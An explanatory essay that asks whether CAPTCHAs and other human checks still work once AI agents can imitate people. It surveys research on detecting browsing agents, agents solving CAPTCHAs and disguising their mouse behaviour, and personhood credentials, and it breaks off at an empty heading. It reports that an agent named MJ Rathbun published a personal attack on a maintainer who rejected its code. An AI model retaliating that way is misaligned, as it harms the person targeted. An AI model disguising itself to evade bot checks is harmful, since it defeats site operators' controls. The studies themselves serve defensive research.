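# Whether checks for human users remain useful once AI agents can imitate people

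## What human checks are for and what imitation changes

A human check is any test or proof that an online service uses to decide whether a human is present or is behind an account. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that its designers expected people to find easy and software to find hard. Services have used human checks since the late 1990s to keep out spam, fraud and mass registration, largely because they cost so little to run. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing, posting or buying. AI agents now pass many of these checks, and many of the agents that do are carrying out tasks people gave them.

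Suppose a site sells concert tickets, at most six to a buyer, and receives an order for two. A fan may have placed it by hand, or the fan's AI agent may have placed it. In the second case the fan is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The order may also come from a reseller who runs a thousand agents, each with its own account, and plans to resell the seats at double the price. All three orders can look alike to the site. The site wants to sell to the fan, whether the fan orders by hand or through an agent, but a test that separates humans from software treats the fan's agent the same as the reseller's agents.

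Resellers like these are already a problem. In October 2026 the country singer Garth Brooks added a matinee in Kansas City, and more than 90,000 users joined the online queue. Brooks's team said that most of them were bots, which tied up seats across the floor and lower bowl. The venue and its ticketing company stopped the sale and Brooks cancelled the show, according to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026). IBTimes UK's *RAYE Changes Ticket Pre-Sale After 'AI Bots' and Scalpers Flood Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that the singer Raye scrapped a presale process the same month, after 1.8 million sign-ups for 5,000 tickets. In both cases the artist's side blamed bots, and neither article shows how much of the traffic came from AI agents and how much from plain scripts.

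### Four properties in one question

The question "Is this a human?" conflates four things a service might want to know. Presence means that a human is at the keyboard now. Uniqueness means that each person counts only once on the service, or a fixed number of times. Identity means that the account belongs to a particular, known person. Accountability means that someone answers for what the account does, whether by paying, losing access or going to court.

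Presence, identity and accountability do not always occur together. A worker who solves puzzles all day for somebody else's software supplies only presence, while a bank customer who lets an agent pay a bill supplies identity and accountability with nobody at the keyboard. In 2020, Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues proposed CanDID, a system to give each user a single private identity based on documents such as a driving licence. Juels explains in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that CanDID cannot ensure that a person rather than an AI is driving the activity, but it does make users more accountable.

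In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes an AI agent named MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, an open-source charting project. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. The human who ran the agent was hard to trace and never had to take responsibility. A puzzle at sign-up would have changed little, since the operator could have solved it by hand and then let the agent run on its own.

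A case now before a US federal court centres on uniqueness. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group in August 2025. It alleges that the broker used 49 Ticketmaster accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per buyer. That is an average of between five and six tickets per account, so any one account, seen alone, might have passed for a keen fan's. The complaint describes more than 13,000 accounts in all, thousands of credit card numbers, and SIM boxes, which hold many phone SIM cards and collect the verification codes that Ticketmaster texts to buyers.

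In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a ticket broker argued that the BOTS Act, the 2016 US law on ticket buying, could not apply to it because it used no bots. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in April 2026. The statute forbids "any person" to get round a ticket limit, and the judge reasoned that the same harm could come from "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish". The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not settle whether the FTC has its facts right. If the broker's account is true and humans made every purchase, a perfect test for human presence would have let all of them through.

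### The Sybil attack

Security researchers call what the broker allegedly did a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many separate participants to gain influence or evade limits. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* defined the term for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that know nothing of each other divide up storage or calculations. Such a network is safe because it spreads work over several independent partners, and it loses that safety if those partners are really one actor.

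Douceur proved that strangers on a network cannot reliably establish that they are distinct unless some trusted authority vouches for them. Without an authority, the only direct way for two participants to show that they are two is to do something that one alone could not. That leaves a pair of holes:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants (rounded down).
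- If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, even one attacker with modest resources can pass as any number of participants. It finishes one test, frees up its resources and takes the next.

The theorem concerns computing power and bandwidth, but the second hole fits the CAPTCHA rather well. A site sets its puzzle whenever somebody signs up, so one solver, human or machine, can open account after account. Douceur's exception also matters, because an authority that ties each identity to one entity can stop the attack. Such an authority may not be obvious. A network that tells its members apart by internet address, for instance, relies on whoever assigns the addresses.

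### What services want from the checks

According to Communications of the ACM, CAPTCHAs were meant to protect free email accounts and limits on concert tickets, and to prevent fake comments, spam and content theft, among other things. DiResta gives two more reasons to check for humans: restaurant reviews and online debate rely on "one-person-one-vote" logic, and advertisers want to reach real people. Elon Musk tried to get out of buying Twitter by arguing that it had far more bots than it had disclosed.

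The fullest treatment of human checks is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere. It discusses free trials limited to one per person, ticket scalping, and government consultations, such as the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. It also raises concerns about sockpuppets, which are accounts that pose as separate people who do not exist.

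Sorting these purposes by the property that each one needs gives the following picture.

| Purpose | Property it needs | Effect of an agent acting with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting load on servers | Strictly none of the four, only a cap on requests; uniqueness keeps a per-person cap honest | Harmless within the cap |
| One free trial, or six tickets, per person | Uniqueness | Harmless if the principal claims only once |
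| Counting votes and reviews | Uniqueness | Harmless for a vote that the principal decided on; doubtful for a review of a meal nobody ate |
| Stopping fraud | Accountability, plus identity where money or an existing account is at stake | Harmless if the principal answers for it |
| Showing adverts to people | Presence, plus uniqueness for measuring the audience | Defeats the purpose, since nobody sees the advert |
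| Assuring someone that they are talking to a person | Presence, for as long as the conversation lasts | Defeats the purpose |

Human presence matters for its own sake only in the last two rows; in the others, it was a proxy for something else. Even in those two rows, a puzzle at entry is a weak guarantee of presence, because a person can solve it and then have software communicate for them.

DiResta names two ways the older web is failing, which correspond to the middle of the table. In "Sybil collapse", one human can run a thousand convincing agents, and every system that assumes individuals can be counted starts to fail. In "attribution collapse", nobody can tell whether an agent is posing as a person, working on a person's behalf or substituting its own judgment for that person's, so it becomes unclear who is responsible.

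### How humanity came to stand in for harmlessness

According to Communications of the ACM, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first of these checks in 1997. It showed visitors blurred, squiggly letters and asked them to type them out. A few years later, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University named such checks CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Later versions used sums, audio clips, and grids of photographs in which users had to pick out the buses or traffic signals.

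All of these tested what a visitor could do. The "I'm not a robot" checkbox came next, and it quietly scored mouse movements to test how the visitor acted. Later systems such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 dropped the visible test and gave each visitor a risk score in the background. These newer checks use interaction signals, meaning how a visitor moves the mouse, types and times actions, and what its browser reveals. Asking for a phone number was a different kind of check. It roughly limited how many accounts a person could open, because phone numbers were harder to get than email addresses, but it didn't show whether a human was typing. Virtual numbers then weakened that limit.

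People were getting around CAPTCHAs long before AI could solve them. Among the earliest methods were credential farms, which pay people to pass human checks for someone else's accounts or trick them into doing so. Adler and colleagues put the going rate at fractions of a cent per CAPTCHA.

The checks worked mostly because they made many bot attacks unprofitable. Adler and colleagues note that many services that use CAPTCHAs wanted only this and never hoped to make attacks impossible. A fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA deters a spammer who expects to earn less than that from each account, but it is negligible to a ticket reseller. By the FTC's figures, the 273 Swift tickets resold for $119,227, or about $2,400 for each of the 49 accounts, before subtracting the price of the tickets. A puzzle was never much of a barrier to resellers making that much, so ticket sellers also had to count cards,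 phones and addresses.

For lower-value abuse, being human was a decent proxy for being harmless, for two reasons. First, ordinary visitors had no software that could browse and buy for them, so a script filling in a sign-up form was usually unwelcome, and automation was crude enough that a few distorted letters could stop it. Second, convincing deception required people to write the posts and keep up the conversations. Adler and colleagues argue that this reliance on human labour limited both the scale and the quality of attacks. Anyone running sockpuppets could use basic automation, which was cheap but easy to spot, or hire staff in low-wage countries, which was more convincing but cost more with every account.

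### What has changed

Adler and colleagues describe two trends that upset this arrangement. The first, which they call indistinguishability, consists of three abilities. AI systems can write as if from human experience, produce human faces and voices, including on live video, and act on websites much as people do, which includes solving CAPTCHAs. Criminals have already used the second ability for fraud. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired them roughly $25.5 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Since a face on a video call no longer proves that a person is present, a ticked box is unlikely to be stronger evidence.

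The 2024 paper predicted that systems that look for odd browsing patterns would catch AI agents at first but become less effective as agents learned to copy the way people use a site. A service that can no longer tell agents from people has to make its test harder or its filter stricter, and either change turns away more real people.

The paper calls the other trend scalability. The price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling, and anyone can download open-weights models and run them where the developer cannot monitor them. Labour costs therefore no longer limit attackers as they once did. Neither trend would do as much damage alone. If a perfect imitation of a person cost as much as hiring one, attackers would be roughly where they were before. The old checks were built to catch cheap, clumsy bots.

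Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, counts 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025, fifteen times as many as three years before. It also says that Ticketmaster rejects 99.7% of 25 million daily attempts to open an account. Live Nation has an interest in these figures, since it is lobbying for stricter laws on resale, and it does not explain what it counts as an attack. The rise may not be due to AI. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many of the rejected were people. If the rate is accurate, about 75,000 new accounts still get through each day, and it is not known how many of those are opened by bots.

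The third change is that many agents are now welcome. Ticketmaster blocks 20 billion bots a month, but it also wants its listings to come up first when customers consult chatbots, and it plans to put an AI agent into its own app and website, as Pollstar (2026) reported. Fans have begun asking AI to find their seats, according to PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026), and the reseller SeatGeek has built tools for them. One supplier to zoos and theme parks now feeds live prices and availability to AI platforms so that visitors can find and buy tickets there, according to blooloop's *How Gateway Ticketing Systems is putting live ticket inventory into agentic commerce* (2026). DiResta expects most agent activity to be harmless tasks like these, such as booking, scheduling and summarising. Twenty years ago a site lost almost nothing by blocking all software, but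 now it may be blocking customers.

### Three answers

One response is to keep detecting automation and improving the detectors. The best argument for this is that a check that lets some bots through can still be worth having if it makes abuse unprofitable.

Adler and colleagues want to add personhood credentials to the tools that services already use, such as CAPTCHAs, to improve on some and complement others. A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing the holder's identity. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The credential relies on an offline step and on cryptography, and an AI can't get past either by acting human.

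The remaining option is to judge users by their behavior rather than check whether they are human. Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, told Communications of the ACM that a machine can learn to do anything a human can do, and that "we should focus on identifying and preventing bad behavior" instead.

People use "behaviour" for two kinds of evidence. Adler and colleagues, for example, group CAPTCHAs, browser tests and the search for suspiciously coordinated accounts together as "behavioral filters". Interaction signals, such as mouse movements and browser details, help a service guess whether a visitor is automated. Conduct signals, which are what an account does, to whom and with which other accounts, help it guess whether the account is abusive. A service might block the fan's agent from the ticket site because of its interaction signals, even though its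 conduct raises no concern, but it could catch a broker with a room full of human buyers only through conduct signals.

Imitation directly weakens interaction signals. An agent can move a mouse exactly as a person would, but this does not hide the fact that 49 accounts with one owner all bought many tickets to the same concert. Conduct signals like this are also vulnerable, though. One way to link such accounts is through quirks of the script that runs them, and Adler and colleagues point out that AI agents could vary their habits enough to make those links hard to find.

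## The case that agents can still be told from people

A check that misses some bots can still be enough if it makes abuse unprofitable. Suppose a spammer pays one cent for each attempt to open an account and expects to earn five cents from every account opened. If a check stops nine attempts in ten, each account costs the spammer ten cents on average, so the scheme loses money. hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, defended its puzzles on these grounds in February 2026, adding that they also slow attacks down.

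The other argument for detection is that imitating a person's writing is easier than imitating a person using a device. A model only has to produce the right words to pass for human in writing, but an agent on a website also needs a plausible internet address, browser settings that agree with each other, and mouse movements and keystrokes with human timing. A single contradiction may expose it. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University doubts that this is much of an obstacle, and told Communications of the ACM that machines can now pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, and that AI can also emulate natural keyboard and mouse movements.

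Vendors' own figures are weak evidence of whether agents can still be told from people. Thales (2026), which sells bot protection, says it blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in 2025. That count includes any people its systems mistook for bots and leaves out every bot they missed. Small sites' figures have the same problem. In *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, Ullrich (2026) reviewed a few months of using Turnstile, a check made by the internet security company Cloudflare. About one request in 300 had passed, and Ullrich concluded that 99.7% of requests came from bots. That is true only if the check never failed a person, and Ullrich had already noticed a false alarm on the login page. Measuring how well detection works requires knowing in advance which visitors are agents.

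### From the first connection to the challenge

A website can begin to assess a visitor before the page has loaded. It can first check the visitor's internet address against lists, kept by various services, of addresses that have sent abuse before and addresses in data centres, where a lot of software runs but few people browse. When the visitor's browser then opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports. This list differs from program to program, so the site can often work out which program sent it.

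In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how much these clues reveal. In January and February 2026, they sent six AI agents to websites they had built as traps. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs on remote servers, could be identified every time from its opening message alone. Agents that run on the user's own computer were much harder to recognise at this stage because they share their owner's address and often the same browser.

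Once the page loads, a script can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and many other settings, which together make up a browser fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. The script can also look for settings that contradict each other. For example, Crawl4AI, an open-source agent, reported an older browser version than the one it was running.

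Automation software also leaves clues. Many agents have no mouse or keyboard and send commands to the browser through a tool such as Playwright, which programmers also use for ordinary scripts. Some of these tools set a flag in the browser that marks it as automated. Others click without first moving the mouse, or scroll a page without a turn of the scroll wheel.

Cursor movement and typing also help distinguish agents from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students using the same website. The students moved the cursor in continuous curves, while the agents' cursors jumped straight to their targets. Three agents pasted their text, and three others typed it with average gaps of roughly one to ten milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

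According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare combines several detection engines into one bot score and can keep analysing interaction signals throughout a session. The website decides how to respond to each score. It might admit visitors who look human, block those who look automated and give uncertain cases a challenge.

The challenge may be a puzzle, or a calculation that the visitor's computer must finish before the page opens. One visitor will hardly notice the calculation, but someone who opens a million pages has to pay for the computing power to run it a million times. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 combines scoring with puzzles. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* explains that the visitor first clicks a checkbox, and the grid of street photographs appears only if the click or the visitor's earlier activity looks suspicious.

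### Catching agents without catching people

Recall is the share of agents that a detector catches, and a false positive is a person it wrongly flags. A website can nearly always improve recall by flagging visitors on weaker evidence, but it will also wrongly flag more people.

High recall means very little on its own. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that caught 100% of agents using only the straightness of the cursor's path, but it did so by labelling every visitor an agent. People, ordinary bots and agents each made up a third of the test set, so two-thirds of its labels were wrong.

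False positives also affect some people more than others. Someone who deletes cookies and uses a virtual private network, which hides the visitor's address, gives a detector less information. Migliardi told Communications of the ACM that people who wipe such traces to protect their privacy look like machines. A website can't tell from these two measures alone how many of its flagged visitors are agents, because that also depends on how common agents are in its traffic.

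### What gives an agent away

Choudhary and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether existing kinds of detector can identify agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright. The agent worked on ten tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia. For comparison, the team used more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and generated 5,000 artificial bot sessions.

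They first trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, and then ran the agent sessions through them. The worst, a simple neural network, classified 39.1% of the sessions as human, or about 400 of the 1,025. Two others classified 34.5% and 30.0% as human. The fourth classified every session as a bot. The team then added a third label, "agent", and trained three kinds of detector on examples of all three groups, ten times each. In all 30 runs, the detectors identified every agent and never labeled a person or an ordinary bot as one.

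In Choudhary and colleagues' own results, the fourth detector had only two labels and missed nothing, so their conclusion that two-label detectors are structurally unable to deal with agents looks too strong. They call its success coincidental because it relied on the absence of scroll events and mouse movements, but the three-label detectors rely on much the same signals. The more convincing reason to add a label is that it lets a site treat agents differently from crude bots. A ticket seller could let a fan's agent in and still turn a simple script away.

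The team's detectors could catch every agent with two simple measurements, how often mouse-movement events arrived and how much the length of clicks varied. A click sent through Playwright lasted under two milliseconds, against about 110 for the average person in the comparison data. The team had also designed four measurements to detect the rhythm they expected from agents, a pause while the model worked out what to do and then a burst of actions, but the detectors didn't need them. The detectors were recognising the automation software and relied very little on signs of the model's reasoning.

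The detector's perfect score may partly reflect differences between the two collections of data, because the recordings of people came from a different project and showed only mouse puzzles. The team checked for the most obvious form of this problem by removing all typing and scrolling data, and the score stayed perfect, but there could still be subtler differences in how the two projects made their recordings. The study also covers only one AI model and one automation tool.

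Models do leave some traces in how they act. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) took visitors already known to be agents and tried to identify which of 14 AI models controlled them, using only their actions and the timing between them. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a detector's labels that are correct) and equals 100% only when both are perfect. Guessing would give an F1 of about 7%. The score was 96% for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks and 45% for the hardest on another.

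These fingerprints depend on the harness, the software that carries a model's decisions to the browser. When the team trained a classifier on agents in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, it did little better than chance. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. As in the study by Choudhary and colleagues, the software around the model shaped much of what a website can observe. A detector therefore needs new examples whenever that software changes.

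Lugoloobi and colleagues see their result mainly as a danger to users, because if the operator of a hostile website knows which model is visiting, they can pick an attack that works on it.

### Detectable in the laboratory, admitted in practice

Wang and colleagues compared agents and people more fairly than Choudhary's team did, because their agents and students performed the same tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 runs. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse signals told the seven agents and the students apart with an F1 score of 99.9%. A classifier that used browser fingerprints alone reached only 82%, largely because several of the agents ran in identical browsers.

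The classifier did worse on a task missing from its training, with F1 falling to between 63% and 80% when it used only typing, scrolling and mouse signals. Some of the errors may have been confusions between one agent and another, which matter less to a website than mistaking an agent for a person. Adding browser fingerprints raised F1 to between 93% and 97%, but the experiment's setup may explain part of that improvement. The agents that ran locally all used the same few laboratory computers, while the students used their own, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the laboratory's machines.

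Speed also matters, because a website's operator would like to decide whether a visitor is an agent before the visitor has finished. With all signals combined, accuracy levelled off after about a minute of activity. With only typing, scrolling and mouse signals, it took about three minutes, by which time a visitor may have filled in a short sign-up form and left.

A researcher's ability to recognise an agent doesn't help a website whose defences don't check for the same signals. Wang and colleagues switched on the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free service and retested all seven agents. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks.

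Fayolle and colleagues found a similar gap with a wider range of defences. They protected nine websites with CAPTCHAs, calculations, Cloudflare's free tools, lists of unwelcome bots, and combinations of these. Simple scripts failed most of the stronger checks, and one CAPTCHA stopped most of the agents. But two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on every site when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

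The same team then trained a classifier on the data that these visits had left behind. Its accuracy at naming the tool behind each visit, or recognising a human one, depended heavily on which clues it had:

| Clues available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Internet address | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
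| All three | 99.3% |

So even the two most successful agents could be identified from their visits. But the human visits came from the researchers, who browsed the sites on two Linux computers. Some of the agents ran on the same computers, so hardware differences can't explain why the classifier separated those agents from the humans. Still, data from two computers provides very little evidence of how often the classifier would mistake other people, with other machines and browsers, for agents. A commercial detector has to avoid that mistake across millions of visitors.

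### The fall of the puzzle

Puzzles have held up much worse than background signals. Live Science reports that as early as 2016, researchers could use cheap AI tools to solve reCAPTCHA v2's image grids about 70% of the time. In 2024, Andreas Plesner, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, and colleagues built a model that solved them 100% of the time. But Plesner told Live Science that many of the system's safeguards concerned "how you solve it". If too many puzzles were solved from one internet address, reCAPTCHA gave that address harder ones or blocked it.

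Plesner's model did only one job, and general-purpose agents, which meet CAPTCHAs in the middle of other tasks, took longer to catch up. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, and people did far better. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* reported higher success rates for agents in March 2026, and Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in *HLL* in June 2026.

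For eight of those kinds of puzzle, Song's team also ran a stricter version that rejects a correct answer if the clicks and drags behind it don't look right. In October, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) returned to puzzles of this sort with newer models in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*.

| Study | What counted as a pass | Best general-purpose agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | Right answer | 40.0% | 93.3% |
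| *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, March 2026 | Right answer | 59.9% | – |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Right answer | 90.0% | – |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Right answer, reached in an acceptable way | 45.0% | – |
| Song and colleagues, October 2026 | Right answer, reached in an acceptable way | 80.0% | – |

The puzzles differ between studies, so the table doesn't show a clean trend, and the rate for people applies only to the 2025 set. Still, a puzzle that accepts any right answer no longer separates people from the best agents by much. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.0% in June, although GPT-5.4 solved only 70.0% of the same puzzles and some other models solved fewer than one in five. Special training also raised an open model's score on the March paper's puzzles from 39.3% to 84.2%.

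The June results are good evidence that the way people use a device is harder to imitate than their answers. On the eight kinds of puzzle that had a stricter version, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88.0% of the time but passed only 23.8% once its clicks and drags also counted. By October, however, GPT-5.5 was passing 80.0% of such puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 75.6%. Between the two studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 45.0% to 76.7% on nearly the same kinds of puzzle. The model had not changed, so most of the gain probably came from better software around it. Neither study reproduced everything a commercial detector checks, such as the visitor's address and history.

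Puzzles may still slow an attacker down, as hCaptcha argues. In the October study, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 112 seconds on each attempt and processed about 38,000 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. That probably costs more than paying a worker in a CAPTCHA farm a fraction of a cent to solve a puzzle by hand. So the leading models may not have made puzzles any cheaper to beat for an attacker who already pays people. Open models that the attacker can train and run privately could make them cheaper.

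### Agents that hide

Most of the high detection rates come from tests of agents that did not try to hide. Wang and colleagues say this was true of their seven agents, and they expect the differences between agents and people to shrink as agents become more human-like. Their results, and most of those from Fayolle's team, describe agents that an ordinary customer would install and use with standard settings.

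Some products offer a "stealth" mode, but Fayolle and colleagues found that it often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI's version changed browser settings into combinations that real browsers rarely have. BrowserUse's version sent its visits from addresses that Cloudflare and Google already distrusted. Because these are flaws in two particular products, they are weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

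Choudhary and colleagues tried harder to fool their own detectors by giving agents curved cursor paths, then human-like delays, and finally recordings of real people's mouse movements. The detectors still caught every session, including all 524 that used the recordings. This is strong evidence that they work against agents using the same kind of automation software, which leaves traces however natural the cursor's path looks. The team expects that agents that control the computer in another way would probably escape detection.

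Defenders can also adapt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier became much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. Such retraining requires examples of the new disguise that are known to come from agents. Researchers can produce these themselves, but a website may never learn which of its visitors were disguised agents.

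In the least encouraging result for detectors, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in November that agents built to look human passed all the checks the study tested (*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*).

On this evidence, a website that collects the right signals can often recognise an agent that isn't hiding, but it can't count on recognising one whose operator has worked hard to disguise it. This is a problem for the ticket seller, whose checks would easily catch a fan who installs a popular agent and leaves the settings alone but could miss a reseller. A reseller who expects to take in about $2,400 per account can afford a better disguise, or can pay people to do the buying.

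Detection makes more sense against cheap, large-scale abuse. Fayolle and colleagues point out that agents cost more to run than simple scripts, because they need an advanced model and a full browser, and that this currently limits mass use to well-funded operators. A spammer who earns a few cents per account may be unable to afford an agent, let alone a well-disguised one, but Fayolle and colleagues expect the price to fall.

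Even some companies that sell bot detection now doubt that they should be looking for automation. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes a customer's agent and a fraudster's agent that behave alike at the checkout. The company writes that the old choice of "bot or not" "no longer holds", though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a newer product.

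## The case for personhood credentials

Software can in principle send a website any data that a person's device can, so a check based on how users interact with the site works only until somebody builds a better imitation. Adler and colleagues argue that proof of personhood should rest on an offline step, such as appearing in person or holding a physical document, and on cryptography, because imitation supplies neither. Writing, clicking and talking exactly like a person doesn't help an agent forge a digital signature, which requires solving a hard mathematical problem.

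Proponents also argue that the other remedies fall short. Tools that detect AI-generated text would miss a thousand sockpuppet accounts that only repost what real people wrote. Fees keep out poorer users, while scammers who turn a profit can afford them. A selfie with a driving licence reveals the visitor's identity when the site only needs to know that the visitor is a person, and AI can now fake the picture. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect in bulk.

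Personhood credentials build on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first described in the 1980s. An anonymous credential lets its holder prove one fact, such as being over 18, without letting anyone link the proof to the holder's identity or to other uses of the credential. A personhood credential proves that an issuer believes the holder is a real person and had not given that person a credential before.

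### How a credential works

Adler and colleagues don't prescribe a design, but a typical one would work as follows for the fan who wants concert tickets. The fan enrols once:

1. The fan gives an issuer, such as a state agency, evidence of being a real person. The offline step can lie in the past, since a passport shows that its holder once went through in-person checks. A photograph of a passport is much weaker evidence than the signed data on its chip, because AI can fake a photograph.
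2. The issuer checks that it has not enrolled this person already, for example by looking up the passport number in its records.
3. The fan's phone generates a long random number, the secret, and keeps it. It sends the issuer a sealed version, called a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it.
4. The issuer signs the commitment. The secret and the signature together form the credential.

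When the ticket site later asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose the fan wants to prove that they know a secret number x, and everybody knows that 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Anyone can work out that x is 7 because the numbers are so small, but if they were hundreds of digits long, no published method could find x in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

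- The fan picks a random number, say 4, and sends the site the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
- The site replies with a random challenge, say 3.
- The fan multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the fan drops two elevens and sends 3.
- The site compares 2³ with 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8, so it accepts.

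The random number hides the secret x, so the answer gives the site no new information about it. Someone who didn't know x could prepare an answer to only one possible challenge, and real systems choose from so many that they would have almost no chance of guessing the right one.

A personhood credential needs a longer proof of the same general kind. The phone proves that it holds a secret the issuer has signed, without showing either the secret or the signature. It also sends a pseudonym and proves that it computed the pseudonym correctly. In simple form, the pseudonym is

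**P = H(s, v)**

where s is the secret, v is the name of the service and H is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same output, but the output looks random and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the secret.

The fan who returns to the ticket site therefore produces the same P and can't pass for a newcomer. On a forum, v is different, so P is different too, and the two sites would find no match if they pooled their records. The issuer couldn't help them, because it signed the secret without seeing it. Adler and colleagues require that nobody be able to link a holder's uses of the credential across services, even if the services and the issuer collude. Estonia's national identity card also relies on cryptography, but it is meant to show which cardholder did something.

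The guarantee covers only the credential. The two sites can still link the accounts if the fan gives both the same email address or visits them with a distinctive browser.

### The arithmetic of limits

If a service accepts credentials from m issuers and allows k accounts for each credential, one person can open at most m × k accounts. To allow more than one account per credential, the service can let the phone add a counter i to the formula, so that P = H(s, v, i), and require proof that i is between 1 and k. The holder can then open up to k accounts with that credential, and the service can't link them to each other.

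Someone who wants to run 1,000 sockpuppets must now find other people's credentials to use:

| Accepted issuers (m) | Accounts per credential (k) | Most accounts one person can open | People needed for 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 334 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 167 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 67 |

In an online poll with 2,000 genuine voters, an operator with 1,000 sockpuppets would cast a third of all votes, but only about 0.15% if limited to three accounts.

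This limit is the most direct answer yet proposed to what DiResta, a co-author of the credentials paper, calls "Sybil collapse". It holds however well AI agents imitate people, and the service doesn't have to work out which accounts are automated. The issuers act as the trusted authority that Douceur's theorem requires.

For ticket sales, the credentials may limit buyers less than the calculation suggests. With three issuers and one account per credential, each person could open three accounts, so a broker with 13,000 accounts would need credentials from 4,334 people. But a fan could also buy 18 tickets where the site meant to allow six. The broker would still need credentials from 4,334 people but might rent them, which would make the limit useless.

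Credentials also make bans harder to evade. According to Adler and colleagues, suspended users now return by changing their internet address and disguising their browser. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in new accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. With credentials, the service can add a banned user's pseudonym to a blocklist. If that person signs up again, their phone can only produce the same pseudonym, which the service refuses. Where k is one, the person can return using credentials from the other m − 1 issuers, but has none left after m bans.

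This works a little less well when one credential supports several accounts that the service can't link, because it has to catch and ban each one separately. Lost phones are a bigger problem. Someone who loses their phone needs a new credential, but a new secret would produce new pseudonyms and let them escape existing bans. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement leaves thieves with less to gain from a stolen credential, but that making it too easy undermines the limit of one per person. An issuer could restore the old secret from a backup or restrict how often people may replace their credentials.

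### Why several issuers

A single issuer would give the most accurate count, since each person could hold only one credential. Adler and colleagues reject this because that issuer would hold records on everyone who enrolled and could decide who takes part in online life. A government in that position could deny credentials to dissidents. A system that gave people unlimited credentials would need to store very little about them, but it would no longer limit deception. Adler and colleagues settle on one credential per person from each of several issuers, which lets people choose whom to trust while still limiting how many credentials each person can hold.

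When a website accepts several issuers, it can't count its users exactly. If it accepts five, it knows that each person has at most five accounts, which is good enough to stop a large network of bots but not to run a close election. The website can make the count exact by accepting only one issuer, but its users then lose the choice of issuer that the proposal is meant to give them.

The bound also assumes that every accepted issuer does its job. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer might exploit weaknesses in its own system to create fraudulent credentials. If one of five issuers did that, the service would have no limit, even if the other four were careful. They suggest outside audits, but a service would still be wise to accept few issuers and quickly drop any that commits fraud.

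### What the issuer relies on

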